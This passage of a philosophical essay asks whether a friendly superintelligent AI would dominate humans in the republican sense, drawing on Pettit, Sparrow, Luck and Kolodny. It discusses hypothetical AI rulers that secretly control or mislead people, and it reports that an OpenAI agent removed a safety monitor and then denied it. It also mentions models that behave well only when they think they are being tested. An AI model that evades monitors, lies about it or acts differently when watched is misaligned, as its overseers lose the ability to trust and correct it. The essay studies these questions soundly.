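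Pettit's own theory complicates this, though. He lists several ways in which domination can vary by degree, including how psychologically comfortable the powerful agent is with interfering. An agent that can hardly bear to meddle is less able to interfere than one that does it cheerfully. It seems to follow that the AI mathematician dominates people less than a bully with the same powers would, and that a gentle despot dominates them less than a brutal one.

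That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a master's kindness makes no difference to his slaves' freedom. A critic could use it against Sparrow by arguing that a friendly enough AI would hardly dominate anyone. Sparrow's best answer is probably that people can't control the AI's tastes, so if its distaste for meddling faded, nobody else could restore it. This explains why friendliness isn't a check on the AI's power, but it doesn't quite explain why Pettit should count friendliness as reducing that power at all.

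### An AI that only prevents murder

Murder can't be a basic liberty, because it ends all of the victim's liberties. So an AI that stops murders takes away nothing that republicans want to protect. It also makes people freer in relation to one another, since nobody can rule a neighbour by threatening to kill him.

Whether an AI that only prevents murders dominates people depends on what else it could do. If it could only disable weapons during an attack, its power would barely affect anyone's basic liberties, though people would still want a say in whether it treated euthanasia as murder. But to prevent every murder, it would need to know what people plan in private and be able to stop them by force. With those abilities, it could also prevent a strike. If only its own restraint confines it to preventing murder, it dominates people as much as the AI that never interferes. A despot whose police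 happen to arrest only murderers dominates people in the same way.

Even an AI with a narrow aim may need very broad powers. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a scenario by the physicist Max Tegmark in which a "gatekeeper" AI interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another superintelligence, and technological progress stops for good.

### An AI that nobody knows about

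In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "protector god", an almost all-powerful AI makes people happier and hides so well that many of them doubt it exists. We can imagine a version that only watches and whose existence nobody suspects.

A benevolent AI that could interfere at will would still dominate people, even if they didn't know it, because on Pettit's account people can have a master without knowing. A man who secretly kept a valid deed to every house in a village would dominate the villagers in the same way. They would believe they owned their homes, but he could evict anyone tomorrow, and they would live there only because he chose not to use the deed. A despot would find it harder to hide such power from a whole country, because other people have to carry out his orders. An AI with its own machines wouldn't need them, so it could more easily dominate a country in secret, though the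 argument that this is domination is the same for both.

This is the hardest case for Sparrow to make persuasive. People who don't know the AI exists won't flatter it or change their plans to suit it, so their loss of freedom has to matter without any of the effects he describes. If they discovered the AI later, like the worker who read her old contract, they would probably be upset, but perhaps because they had been in danger, which republicans say is a separate complaint from the loss of freedom.

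Tegmark's original "protector god" is easier to object to because it does more than watch. Conn describes it as intervening in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny. If it does this by misleading them about their options, it interferes with them in Pettit's sense, even if they are happy.

### Whether the loss outweighs the benefits

Even if Sparrow is right that a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree, he hasn't shown that they should refuse it regardless of its benefits. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says the benefits would need to be "spectacular indeed". Supporters of friendly AI expect such benefits. Sparrow suspects that these supporters overlook domination partly because their funders already have great power over other people. That may be so, but it doesn't affect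 how large the benefits would be.

Luck compares the decision with boarding a plane. If the best that passengers can hope for is that hijackers will release them after a traumatic few days, they can decide to stay at the airport without asking about the odds. Luck notes that this assumes their other options are no worse, since someone fleeing a massacre might sensibly board. (Luck also argues that people should sometimes want a good ruler to dominate them.) People who already live under a human despot may be in a similar position to the person fleeing. On Sparrow's premises they have a master either way, although they might have some chance of overthrowing the despot and none of overthrowing the AI.

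## What if the AI could never want to harm us?

Sparrow's friendly AI leaves people alone because it wants to, so anyone living under it has to wonder whether it will go on wanting to. Its makers might try to remove that doubt by building an AI that could never want to harm anyone. Tutors can raise a human prince to be gentle, but they can't guarantee that he will never turn cruel. If an AI's makers could give that guarantee, rule by an AI might differ from rule by even the best human despot.

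### Four reasons to hold back

Suppose an AI runs a city's electricity, and the editor of the local newspaper is about to publish an article attacking it. The AI could cut off the power to her presses, but the power stays on and she publishes.

The AI may happen to be kind. For example, it might favor a lively press now, but an update or a run of hostile headlines might change that. Like a despot in a good mood, it can still interfere at will.

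Or the AI may be reliably kind. Its makers have tested it with insults, lies and threats, and it has never interfered with anyone's supply. The editor is much safer with this AI, but nothing would stop it from punishing her if it decided to, and the same is true of a human despot of settled good character.

Perhaps the AI's make-up rules out hostile wishes, so that no headline or update could ever lead it to want revenge. It is then unclear whether the AI "can" interfere. It has the means to cut her off and would do so if it wanted to, but it can't want to.

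The AI might instead hate the editor but be unable to stop the city's engineers from switching her presses to another power supply within a minute. Because it can't interfere at will, she is freer to publish, by republican standards, under this hostile AI than under the reliably kind one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit held in 2012 that only outside forces reduce domination, by removing the option of interfering, replacing it or putting it "cognitively off the menu". Frank Lovett likewise denies that powerful people can reduce domination by regulating themselves. Pettit allows one exception, for inner forces that disable an agent as a deep-seated neurosis does.

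An outside check can work without making interference impossible. A law against domestic violence leaves a husband physically able to hit his wife, but he can no longer do it without risking punishment, and some philosophers think that is the kind of ability that matters for domination. Fines and prison restrain people because people mind them. An AI might not, so it might need a stronger check, such as the engineers' switch.

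Some critics think republicans undervalue character. The encyclopedia describes the work of Melvin Rogers, who draws on nineteenth-century black American writers such as Martin Delany and Maria Stewart. On his reading, they wanted protection from white Americans' arbitrary power, but they also wanted white Americans to stop regarding black people as worth less. A law can stop a man from attacking his neighbour without changing his opinion of him. The editor likewise has a complaint if the AI that lights her office despises her, even if it can't harm her. This is a reason to want good character as well as outside checks, but it doesn't show that good character can replace them.

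### Hardwired motives

Sparrow thinks people would still be unfree under an AI that never wanted to hurt them, because it could hurt them if it wanted to. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. But an AI whose motives were hardwired that firmly might not be an agent, and so might not be genuinely intelligent. And if its makers had misunderstood people's interests, the hardwiring would make their mistake permanent. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

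Luck replies that a being can be incapable of some desires and still be an agent. Most people can't form a genuine desire to torture an innocent child for fun, perhaps because of their biology, and nobody concludes that they aren't agents. Sparrow may have in mind a much larger set of missing desires, so Luck adds the case of God, as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives of him. This God can't hold any immoral or irrational desire, yet people don't usually think that this stops him from being an agent.

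Pettit's definition of an agent supports Luck here, since it doesn't require an agent to be able to acquire every possible goal. The worry about agency also does little to support Sparrow's case. If a machine with fixed motives isn't an agent, it can't dominate anyone, any more than a storm can. Its makers would have failed to build a superintelligence, but people would still be free, unless the makers used the machine against them.

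The harder question is whether an agent that can't want to be cruel has the power to be cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit holds that in a state of nature, without laws, caring parents dominate their children just as uncaring ones do. So a mother who could never bring herself to hurt her baby would still dominate it. Yet Pettit also accepts that a neurosis can take away someone's power. A prison guard might have such a horror of blood that his arm locks whenever he raises his club. A republican can treat these two people differently because the guard decides to strike and his neurosis stops him, whereas the mother's love is part of her will, so she never decides to strike.

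By this reasoning, it matters how the makers install the limit. An AI that could decide to cut off the editor's power, but whose circuits prevented it from doing so, would be like the guard. An AI that couldn't form the wish at all would be like the mother, and it would dominate the editor. This result is odd because the first AI would be less of a master than the second, even though only the first would have a motive to get the limit removed.

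Republicans could avoid this result by granting that an agent that can never want to interfere has no power to interfere at will. Pettit already grants part of this with his awareness condition. If ignorance about his key keeps the caretaker from dominating the tenants, even though he could learn the truth in a minute, it is hard to see why a permanent inability to want to interfere wouldn't also prevent domination.

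A republican might reply that people need knowledge to carry out their will, just as they need the key, whereas wanting is an exercise of the will itself. If lacking the desire to interfere meant lacking the power, a kindly slave owner would never dominate his slaves. But he could come to want to interfere next week, while an AI with truly fixed motives could not. A republican can therefore accept that such an AI isn't a master and still hold that the slave owner is.

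In practice, this would rarely settle much, because people couldn't easily tell whether the AI's motives were fixed. Good behavior in a million tests is evidence that an AI is reliably kind, but much weaker evidence that nothing could ever make it behave badly. Its makers might know more from how they built it, but everyone else would have to take their word for it.

Sparrow's worry about permanent mistakes is the more serious one. An AI that could never want to harm people might still want to interfere with them. It might stop the farmer from buying his fishing boat, for instance, while wishing him no harm. To protect his freedom, the makers would have to rule out unwanted interference as well as malice, so they would need to tell the AI which choices to leave alone.

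Republicans already have a list of such choices, the basic liberties, but the list changes over time. If the engineers of ancient Rome had hardwired an AI to protect the liberties that Roman citizens enjoyed in Cicero's day, it would still be returning runaway slaves to their owners. Today's makers would presumably do better, but they have no reason to think that their list is the final one. So the features that would make the AI safe from a change of heart would also make it deaf to a good argument. (Luck doubts that people should even want an AI that could never act against their interests, since people's interests are sometimes wicked.)

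### Counting open options

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think freedom can be measured and that republicans have made it mysterious. Both defend a strict version of the view that freedom is the absence of interference. As Pettit notes, they count only prevention, the removal of an option, as interference. Threats still count as prevention, because they remove combinations of options. A robber who demands "your money or your life" leaves you able to keep either one, but not both. Carter and Kramer therefore measure people's freedom by the combinations of actions open to them, and by how likely someone is to remove those combinations.

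Their method accounts for the lucky slave better than Berlin's does. Suppose he has to flatter his master before he may go to market. He can go to market, and he can refuse to flatter, but he probably can't do both. The need to flatter is itself a loss of freedom, so getting better at flattery doesn't make him free. But this restriction depends on how his master would probably react. If the master would never punish anything the slave did, the slave would lose no combinations of actions, and the master's power alone would take away little or none of his freedom. Kramer's own example is a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around him but has no inclination to. It seems strange to say that his neighbours are less free because he is strong.

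An example from the political theorist Ian Shapiro also favours probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a playground bully can beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows he only beats up black children. Many people would say that he dominates the black children and not the white ones. A republican has to say that he dominates them all, and that the black children suffer a further wrong because he actually attacks them. That answer is defensible, since a white child would have no protection if he turned on her, but it isn't the natural one.

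An invented example shows how far apart the two views can be. People in two countries have the same ten options, all of them basic liberties. In one country, a despot can reach only three of the ten, and he blocks each of those with a probability of 0.5. In the other country, an AI could block all ten, but the probability that it will block any given one is only 0.0001. The expected numbers of open options are:

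- under the despot, 7 + (3 × 0.5) = 8.5
- under the AI, 10 × 0.9999 = 9.999

Counting combinations of options widens the gap. If people can take up any combination of the ten options, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. When the blocks are independent, people can expect to have 432 of these under the despot and about 1,023.5 under the AI. On this measure, people lose more than half of their freedom under the despot and almost none under the AI.

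The sum leaves out several things, including the period it covers. If 0.0001 is the chance that the AI will block a given option on a given day, the chance that it will do so at least once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, is 63 per cent. The sum also leaves out whether the losses come together. A single change in what the AI wants might lead it to block all ten options at once. The expected number of options would still be 9.999, but everyone would have a one-in-10,000 chance of losing them all, whereas under the despot nobody ever has fewer than seven.

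We also have no long record of superintelligent rulers from which to estimate the figure of 0.0001. If people thought there was a 15 per cent chance that the AI was secretly hostile and would block every option, they could expect to have about 8.5 options, the same as under the despot.

Carter and Kramer could take all of this into account by doing a more careful sum. A republican would object that even a more careful sum leaves out who controls the probabilities. The despot's subjects keep seven of their options whatever he wants, while people under the AI could lose any of theirs if it wanted. If the AI's 0.0001 rose to 0.5, they could do nothing to bring it down again. So a republican would say that the despot dominates people in three of these choices and the AI in all ten, which reverses the ranking.

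Given these figures, most people would probably prefer to live under the AI, with good reason. This doesn't prove that Carter and Kramer are right about what freedom is, because someone can sensibly accept a master in return for safety. But it does suggest that a republican who ignored the probabilities would give bad advice.

If an AI's make-up really ruled out interference, the probability of interference would be zero and all ten options would be open. Carter and Kramer would then see no difference between this AI and one that the engineers could always stop. Republicans do see a difference. People control the engineers' switch, at least if the engineers answer to them, but nobody controls the AI's motives any longer.

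### Whether republicans worry about mere possibilities

Kolodny makes a related complaint in a 2023 book, which Pettit answers at length. He calls republicans "possibilists" and argues that, when a master treats someone well, their objection is just that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you ...". Kolodny thinks people should care about what actually happens. His own complaint is about subordination, which requires that one person actually exercise or endorse greater power over another, or that the weaker person submit to it.

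His charge seems especially strong against anyone who fears an AI with fixed motives. A despot can turn cruel through a change of mood and remain the same man, but such an AI could be cruel only if it were a differently built machine.

Pettit replies that a power is an actual fact about an agent. A wine glass is fragile while it stands on the shelf, even if nobody ever drops it, and its fragility is a fact about the glass as it is now. Similarly, the employer's power to sack a worker for her opinions consists in the contract and the law as they stand today. What he would do if he turned against her only shows what that power is. (This is different from the mere possibility that someone might gain such a power later.)

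Pettit therefore treats being under another agent's power as a reason for concern in itself, however improbable interference is. He adds that Kolodny partly admits this, since Kolodny grants elsewhere that having power over people depends partly on what one can do to them.

The reply deals with the charge that republicans care only about imaginary worlds, but it doesn't show that the concern about power has any weight of its own when there is no chance of interference. People care that glasses are fragile because glasses get dropped. The usual republican examples can't settle the point, because slave owners, husbands and employers can all change their minds and interfere.

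Pettit's reply to Kolodny may even count against the republican if an AI's motives can't change. If only actual facts matter, they include both the AI's control of the electricity and its inability to want to misuse that control. Pettit says the dominated person worries about what would happen if the other agent's will turned against her. If this AI's will can't turn, a description of its actual powers is incomplete without that fact. So the reply works well for every human despot and for every AI that is reliably kind but could change. It is least convincing if the makers have completely succeeded in building an AI that can't want to harm us, and people have little reason to assume that they have.

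### Who chose its values

If people chose the AI's values themselves, that might seem to make a difference, because the AI would then be carrying out their will, as Bob carries out Andrea's when he withholds the keys to her alcohol cupboard.

Suppose a country holds a referendum on the values of its future AI, the makers build it exactly as the voters asked, and nobody can alter it afterwards. Everyone who voted had a share of control when the AI was made. A girl born the following year had none, and a man who voted yes but regrets it ten years later no longer has any. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, but he expected his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. If he had ordered them never to untie him, he would still have chosen his bonds but would no longer have controlled them. A people that elects a despot for life is in the same position. Choosing the ruler's character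 makes bad rule less likely, but it gives nobody a check on the ruler afterwards.

Continuing control means that people can correct, replace or shut down the AI at any time. OpenAI has tried to write something like this into its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover, but they must remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

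The Japanese newspaper report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a new principle on oversight in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them, and they must not hide relevant information or obstruct a correction. They must accept that their own judgment may be wrong even when they are confident. The principle also covers people's control over future models. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, so no instruction in a conversation can override it.

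The approach avoids some of the trouble Sparrow foresees with hardwired motives. OpenAI wants its models to stay open to correction and doesn't fix a final account of what is good for people. It has published eight versions of the Spec since May 2024. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which predates the October revision, OpenAI explained that it doesn't want its models to try to benefit humanity on their own initiative. If it trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone.

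The Spec also warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model that followed this would tell the farmer about the misery of winter fishing and then help him sell the farm. In one of the Spec's examples, which resembles Andrea's cupboard, a user who once asked GPT not to let her order sweets on impulse now tells it to order a lava cake. GPT should ask whether she means to make an exception, rather than order the cake at once or refuse.

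But if a model lets people switch it off only because OpenAI trained it to, nothing outside the model constrains it, and the training may not have fully worked. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, the company had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

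The Spec contains a rule that could make a model's disposition easier to judge. GPT must treat the side effects of its actions as real even when it sees signs that it is in a test, so that it behaves the same way in tests and in use. Without this rule, a model that behaved well only when it believed it was in a test could pass as reliably kind. People still need a way to control a model that has broken the rules. OpenAI currently has one, since it can retrain or withdraw the models it runs on its own computers.

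This gives control to a company, not to the population. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains the models. Developers can direct the models within those boundaries, and users can direct them within whatever room is left. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text. OpenAI says it will never break its commitment that humans should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, but control by a few hundred employees would satisfy that wording as well as control by everyone.

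Members of the public can comment, and OpenAI says it has made many changes in response. Constantin notes that the company invited people to say where they disagree with the balance the new version strikes. That is more than most companies do, and publishing the rules is valuable because people can hardly challenge a rule they have never seen. But members of the public, like the despot's Friday petitioners, can't force any change, so they can't contest the rules in the republican sense.

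A company that could always stop its AI could still dominate people through it. To control the AI, people would need to control the company, for instance through a legislature that could order it to change the Spec and courts that could enforce the order. For now, a customer who dislikes OpenAI's rules can switch to another company's model, which limits what OpenAI can do to her. She would lose that protection if a single company's AI ran the electricity, the courts and the police.

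## Can domination by a good ruler be justified?

Most replies to Sparrow try to show that a good enough AI would not be anyone's master. Luck accepts that it would be, but argues that its domination could be permissible. People whom a good ruler permissibly dominates have still lost some of their freedom, even if they have no grievance about it, just as a patient whose gangrenous foot is rightly amputated has still lost the foot. Supporters of a good king could make the same argument, so it doesn't depend on the ruler being an AI.

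### The comparison with God

Luck suspects that Sparrow's argument proves too much. God, if there is one, could interfere in people's lives even more easily than a superintelligence could. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's case against a friendly AI seems to face a parallel case against God:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
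3. God would dominate them, because God could interfere in their choices and they could not control it.
4. So people should not want God to exist.

Luck addresses this argument to "pro-theists", people who would like God to exist whether or not they believe in God. They have to reject one of its premises, and Sparrow's argument then fails too, unless that premise is wrong only about God. An atheist who is glad that nobody is in charge of the universe can accept the conclusion of Luck's argument.

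The third premise depends on what God is like. The God of the Old Testament, who had a part in the death of Job's children, clearly interfered in ways that people couldn't control. Luck uses Richard Swinburne's gentler conception, in which God is all-powerful, all-knowing and free of irrational influences. Such a being would be perfectly good, because it would know the best thing to do and have nothing to tempt it away from doing it. But the argument requires only that God be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as a friendly superintelligence, and able to intervene in the world, even if God never has.

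Luck then asks whether any of Sparrow's four reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would leave people unfree applies to the AI but not to God. God's goodness makes no difference, since the AI is good too and goodness gives people no control over either of them. God might consult people before making a decision, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disliked it. Some religious traditions hold that God has already given people some control by giving them free will. Luck replies that free will isn't enough for control in Pettit's sense, since even slaves had it. Sparrow also doubts that a being with hardwired motives is an agent, but that doubt applies to God too, since God can't form immoral desires. Finally, people couldn't look either God or the AI in the eye as an equal.

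There may be a relevant difference, though Luck finds none. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit argues that even a virtuous king dominates his subjects, because virtuous people can become corrupt or give in to temptation. But he concedes that this objection would lose its force against rulers who could not lose their virtue or act against it. He dismisses that idea as fantastical, as it surely is for human beings, but Swinburne believes that God cannot lose his virtue or act against it.

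So a republican could consistently want God to exist and oppose creating a friendly AI, if the AI might go bad. The comparison with God supports rule by an AI much more strongly if the AI's motives can never change than if it is merely reliably kind. The cases also differ because nobody has to decide whether to create God. Someone could hope that a perfectly good being rules the universe and still think it reckless for a company to try to build one.

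Luck also brings in God because of a remark by Pettit. In his 1997 book, after setting out what a republican state should do, Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a state. Luck suggests that this intuition may conflict with Sparrow's, though he allows that the phrase may be only rhetorical. But the state Pettit had described was full of checks on power, and he worried that human beings might not be good enough to keep it going. An incorruptible machine might make an excellent judge in that state, but the citizens would still need to be able to challenge its rulings. Pettit's remark therefore gives some support to AI officials, but only if people can remove them.

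### Two futures

Luck's positive argument is a story with two endings. Humanity builds a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that transform human life. Despite the AI's efforts, people become decadent. They grow afraid that someone will take their luxuries away, and plan to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to having one.

In one ending, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second ending is better, even though the AI in it dominates people. On this view, people should want an AI that never acts against their interests for the wrong reasons.

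Luck therefore revises the first premise to say that people should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate them for the right reasons. Luck calls this optimal freedom, and it doesn't justify interfering with every wrong. The AI should not stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, because the wrong is too small to justify the parent's loss of freedom, but it should stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly suggests that machines morally better than people might discourage them from favouring their own tribes, and that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a bad thing.

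A republican can accept part of this. The humans in Luck's story are about to dominate or kill everyone else, and republicans have never thought that freedom includes a right to be someone else's master. But in the story we also know that the AI will use its power to stop a massacre and for nothing worse. People deciding whether to create such an AI wouldn't know that, and any agent strong enough to prevent a massacre on this scale could also carry one out.

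The AI may be right to stop the attack without being entitled to the power it used. Suppose a military dictator sends troops to protect a minority from a mob. He is right to send them, and his soldiers are right to obey, but his subjects may still try to remove him the next day. Pettit allows for this by distinguishing whether a state's laws are fair from whether the state is legitimate, meaning that the way it exercises power over its citizens is morally justified. People generally ought to obey fair laws whoever made them. But only a legitimate state can require those who object to its laws to work within the system, through elections, courts, protests or civil disobedience. The subjects of a benevolent dictator may try to replace the whole regime, unless the attempt would do too much harm.

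Pettit holds that benefits alone cannot make a dominating state legitimate. He quotes the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". Pettit can accept Luck's view if Luck means only that a dominating AI can do good things. They disagree if Luck means that people would have no legitimate complaint about their position, and comparing the two futures doesn't settle that disagreement, because the comparison covers only what the AI does.

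A good master may also be hard to recognise. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, reply to Luck that relying on a superintelligence to optimise our freedom is highly problematic if we understand how it works, and even more problematic if we don't. Ignorance would be worse because people who didn't understand the AI couldn't tell whether it had stopped them for a good reason, and in Luck's story the people it stops are too corrupt to judge well anyway. Understanding might be dangerous too, because the people who understood the AI best might learn how to steer it, and everyone else would then have human masters as well.

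Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and the comparison with God may make this harder to judge. Luck cites psychological research that found thinking about God makes people more willing to accept decisions by AI, and hopes to draw on that favourable association. But an association can make people trust an AI without giving them any evidence that it is good. Kaebnick, in *If AI Replaced God What Could We Demand of It*, warns against blind acceptance and contrasts it with understanding and good regulation. People living under Luck's AI might come to understand it but couldn't regulate it.

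### How much power it takes to stop an atrocity

To stop the attack in Luck's story, an AI must be able to keep a fleet of starships on the ground, but it doesn't obviously need the power to close newspapers or take people's farms. Pettit's lifesavers, for example, aren't anybody's masters if they can only rescue people in trouble, and close the beach under rules the council can change.

An AI could control the starships' launch codes and nothing else. It would refuse to release them for an unprovoked attack, but it would have no power over anyone's home, job or speech. Attacking other civilizations isn't a basic liberty, so people would lose very little that republicans care about. They might lose no freedom at all if they also controlled the AI. *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination* (Beaumont 2019) reports that John Stuart Mill thought coercion can compromise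 people's freedom of choice even when it isn't domineering, a view Pettit rejects. On Pettit's view, Luck wouldn't need to revise the premise that people should want to be free, because a properly controlled power to stop atrocities is compatible with freedom.

Like the AI that only prevents murder, however, this one might come to need broader powers, because people who wanted their fleet back could build another. How broad those powers would have to be depends on the kind of atrocity. An attack that needs starships or enriched uranium has a few bottlenecks that an AI could guard without affecting most people's lives, but a massacre with machetes has no such bottlenecks.

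It is also hard to say who should control the guard. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas tried to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent in the army. White residents who opposed this couldn't stop him, but he had to answer to the courts, Congress and voters across the country. Answering to a larger public works when the wrongdoers are only part of it. In Luck's story the wrongdoers are the whole of humanity, so the AI has no larger human public to answer to. If people can overrule the AI by a simple vote, it will fail when the galaxy most needs it, but if they can never overrule it, it is their master where starships are concerned.

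One compromise would let people overrule the AI only by a large majority in several votes spread over ten years. That would give a panic time to pass, but people who stayed determined to overrule the AI still could. Luck could reasonably say that the remaining risk justifies a guard that nobody can overrule. But that argument would support uncontrolled power only over a few dangerous machines. It wouldn't justify an AI that could interfere in everything, just as a people's gratitude to a despot for preventing a civil war doesn't justify his power to arrest journalists.

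### Parents and children

Parents are the best real example of permissible domination, and Luck uses this example, drawing on the philosopher Anca Gheaus. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2020) points out that the usual readings of "arbitrary" don't fit small children, who aren't yet entitled to control the people raising them. She counts power over a child as arbitrary when it fails to track the child's interests. These include interests in well-being, such as food, safety and affection, and in respect, such as becoming able to run their own lives and making the decisions they are already mature enough to make.

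By this standard even excellent parents dominate their children to some degree. They choose the family's holiday partly to suit themselves, and they make hundreds of small decisions that nobody reviews. The state could reduce this power by monitoring every meal and bedtime, but this would destroy the intimacy that children need. So Gheaus concludes that children have an interest in being raised by people who hold some dominating power over them, though not in the use of that power against them. She thinks this domination is justified but still regrettable, because it would be better if children could have the intimacy without it.

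Luck wants to reach this kind of verdict about a friendly AI, and it shows that domination isn't always wrong on balance. But Gheaus's reasons apply mainly to children. Parents need discretion because they share a home and a life with their child, whereas an AI could keep ten million people safe and fed without being close to any of them. Luck also acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways that adults aren't. He mentions, without endorsing it, the argument that humans are like children compared with a superintelligence and too immature to govern themselves.

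The biggest difference is that children grow up. Gheaus holds that their freedom of choice should expand as they mature, and that being under a single carer's authority becomes more dominating as they get older. Adults ruled by a superintelligence wouldn't outgrow its rule, because it would still know more than they did however much they learned. The AI might choose to hand over power as they gained experience, whereas the law ends parents' authority whether or not they agree. A regent for a child king also has to step down when the king comes of age. Colonial governments often described the peoples they ruled as children who weren't ready for self-government, and reserved the right to decide when they would be ready.

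Gheaus also rejects the legal scholar John Ferejohn's suggestion to rely on parental virtue, objecting that republicans don't trust virtue to restrain the powerful anywhere else. Her main proposal is to end parents' monopoly of care. Parents would lose the right to shut other caring adults out of a child's life, and every child would have carers outside the home, in good nurseries or through a secular form of god-parenting. A child whose parents treated her badly could then turn to someone else she knew and trusted.

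Anyone who defends an AI ruler by analogy with parents should accept the same limits. They would have to show that no arrangement with less domination could meet people's needs, and that people could turn elsewhere when the AI failed them. A single AI that controlled every hospital and court would be the kind of monopoly Gheaus wants to abolish.

### If people voted for it

Adults sometimes willingly accept another person's power over them. Gheaus gives the example of love, which lets someone hurt us in ways we can't prevent. She thinks this domination is less objectionable because adults can choose whether to put up with it. So permanent rule by an AI or a human monarch might seem less objectionable if the population had voted for it.

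Under an old maxim of Roman law, nobody wrongs a person who consents. Pettit considers two ways people might consent to a state's rule, by agreeing to it or by staying when they could leave. In its pure form, the first would require every citizen to endorse every law, which no real state could achieve. A vote to install a monarch falls far short of that, because if 80 per cent vote for him, the other 20 per cent haven't consented, and neither have people born later.

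Pettit makes the point about later generations when he discusses a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He doubts that a robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests changed, though this is a weaker objection to a superintelligence. He also objects that unless people can reopen the question of whether to keep the robot, later generations will be subject to the will of those who installed it, even though the robot itself couldn't dominate anyone.

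Even the people who voted yes would be dominated from the day their vote took effect, whether the ruler was the AI or the monarch. A man who sells himself into slavery to pay a debt is as much a slave as a man captured by soldiers, because his master can do the same things to him. Under the old marriage laws, a wife had usually consented to marry, but the law still gave her husband power over her. For republicans, people who freely agree to put themselves under such power are still unfree, because the agreement creates that power.

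A law that refuses to enforce slave contracts doesn't stop a person from serving someone for as long as he likes. It only protects him if he changes his mind, which answers the objection that a person who can't sell his freedom isn't fully free. Similarly, a population that trusts an AI can follow its advice every day for a century without giving up the power to stop. A vote to be ruled forever only removes that power. People might want to lose it for a while if they feared their own future moods, as Ulysses did, but that is a reason for a fixed term.

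The right to leave does more to protect people than consent does. A monarch has less power over subjects who can move to a decent country next door, if he can't close the border, but their protection then comes from the open border rather than their consent. People ruled by an AI that governed the whole world would have nowhere to go. Regular votes would also protect people, if the AI or the monarch really had to step down after losing one. Pettit therefore replaces consent with control, and thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they share equally in controlling what it does.

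Consent is a stronger argument for Luck's claim that domination can be permissible. A woman who voted for rule by the AI has less to complain about than her neighbour who voted against it, since nobody forced it on her. But her vote is a poor reason to prevent her from ever withdrawing her consent.

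## Is rule by an AI less degrading than rule by another person?

Niko Kolodny thinks slavery and tyranny are wrong because they set one person beneath another, and that republicans have misunderstood this. If he is right, it could matter a lot whether a ruler is human, because it isn't obvious that anyone can rank below a machine.

### Ranking below another person

Kolodny (2024), in *The Pecking Order*, a summary of his 2023 book of the same name, argues that people have a distinctive objection to ranking beneath someone else in a social hierarchy. He reaches this view by asking what could explain familiar political complaints. According to Wilson's (2024) review of the book, also titled *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny first considers two other explanations. Others may owe the person who complains something that would improve her situation, such as money or safety, or they may have invaded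 what is hers, especially her body.

Suppose a state gives everyone a fair share and uses force only to defend people's rights. Its citizens can't complain that it has deprived them of anything or invaded what is theirs. Many people would still think it had to justify its power over them, and Kolodny thinks this is because some people in it stand above the rest. He makes similar arguments about corruption, discrimination and unequal votes, and he regards the case for his view as cumulative. So a reader who thinks this state has nothing left to justify might still find the argument about discrimination convincing.

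Kolodny calls the higher person Hyman and the lower one Loman. In the simplest case, Hyman has power over Loman, as a slave owner has over a slave. But Loman can also rank below Hyman when Hyman has no power over him. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), his replies to three critics, Kolodny imagines a society where drivers often pick up white hitchhikers but, out of prejudice, never pick up black ones. A driver who doesn't stop isn't interfering with anyone, yet white people can get others to help them and black people can't. Black people also have a lower status if courts punish assaults on white people more severely than assaults on black people, even if both punishments deter equally well and black people are just as safe as white people.

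Republicans would find no domination in the hitchhiking example, because the drivers have no power to interfere, so Kolodny's complaint is broader than theirs in this respect. It is narrower in another, because Hyman's power over Loman doesn't put Loman beneath him unless Hyman uses or endorses it, or Loman submits to it. As Pettit reports, Hyman endorses his power if he accepts gifts that Loman gives to placate him, and Loman submits if he is anxious about what Hyman might do or grateful for what Hyman hasn't done. The worker who had reason to be relieved when her employer smiled at her in the corridor would submit by feeling that relief. If she had never known that he could fire her for her opinions, he would have dominated her without subordinating her.

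### When rank is tolerable

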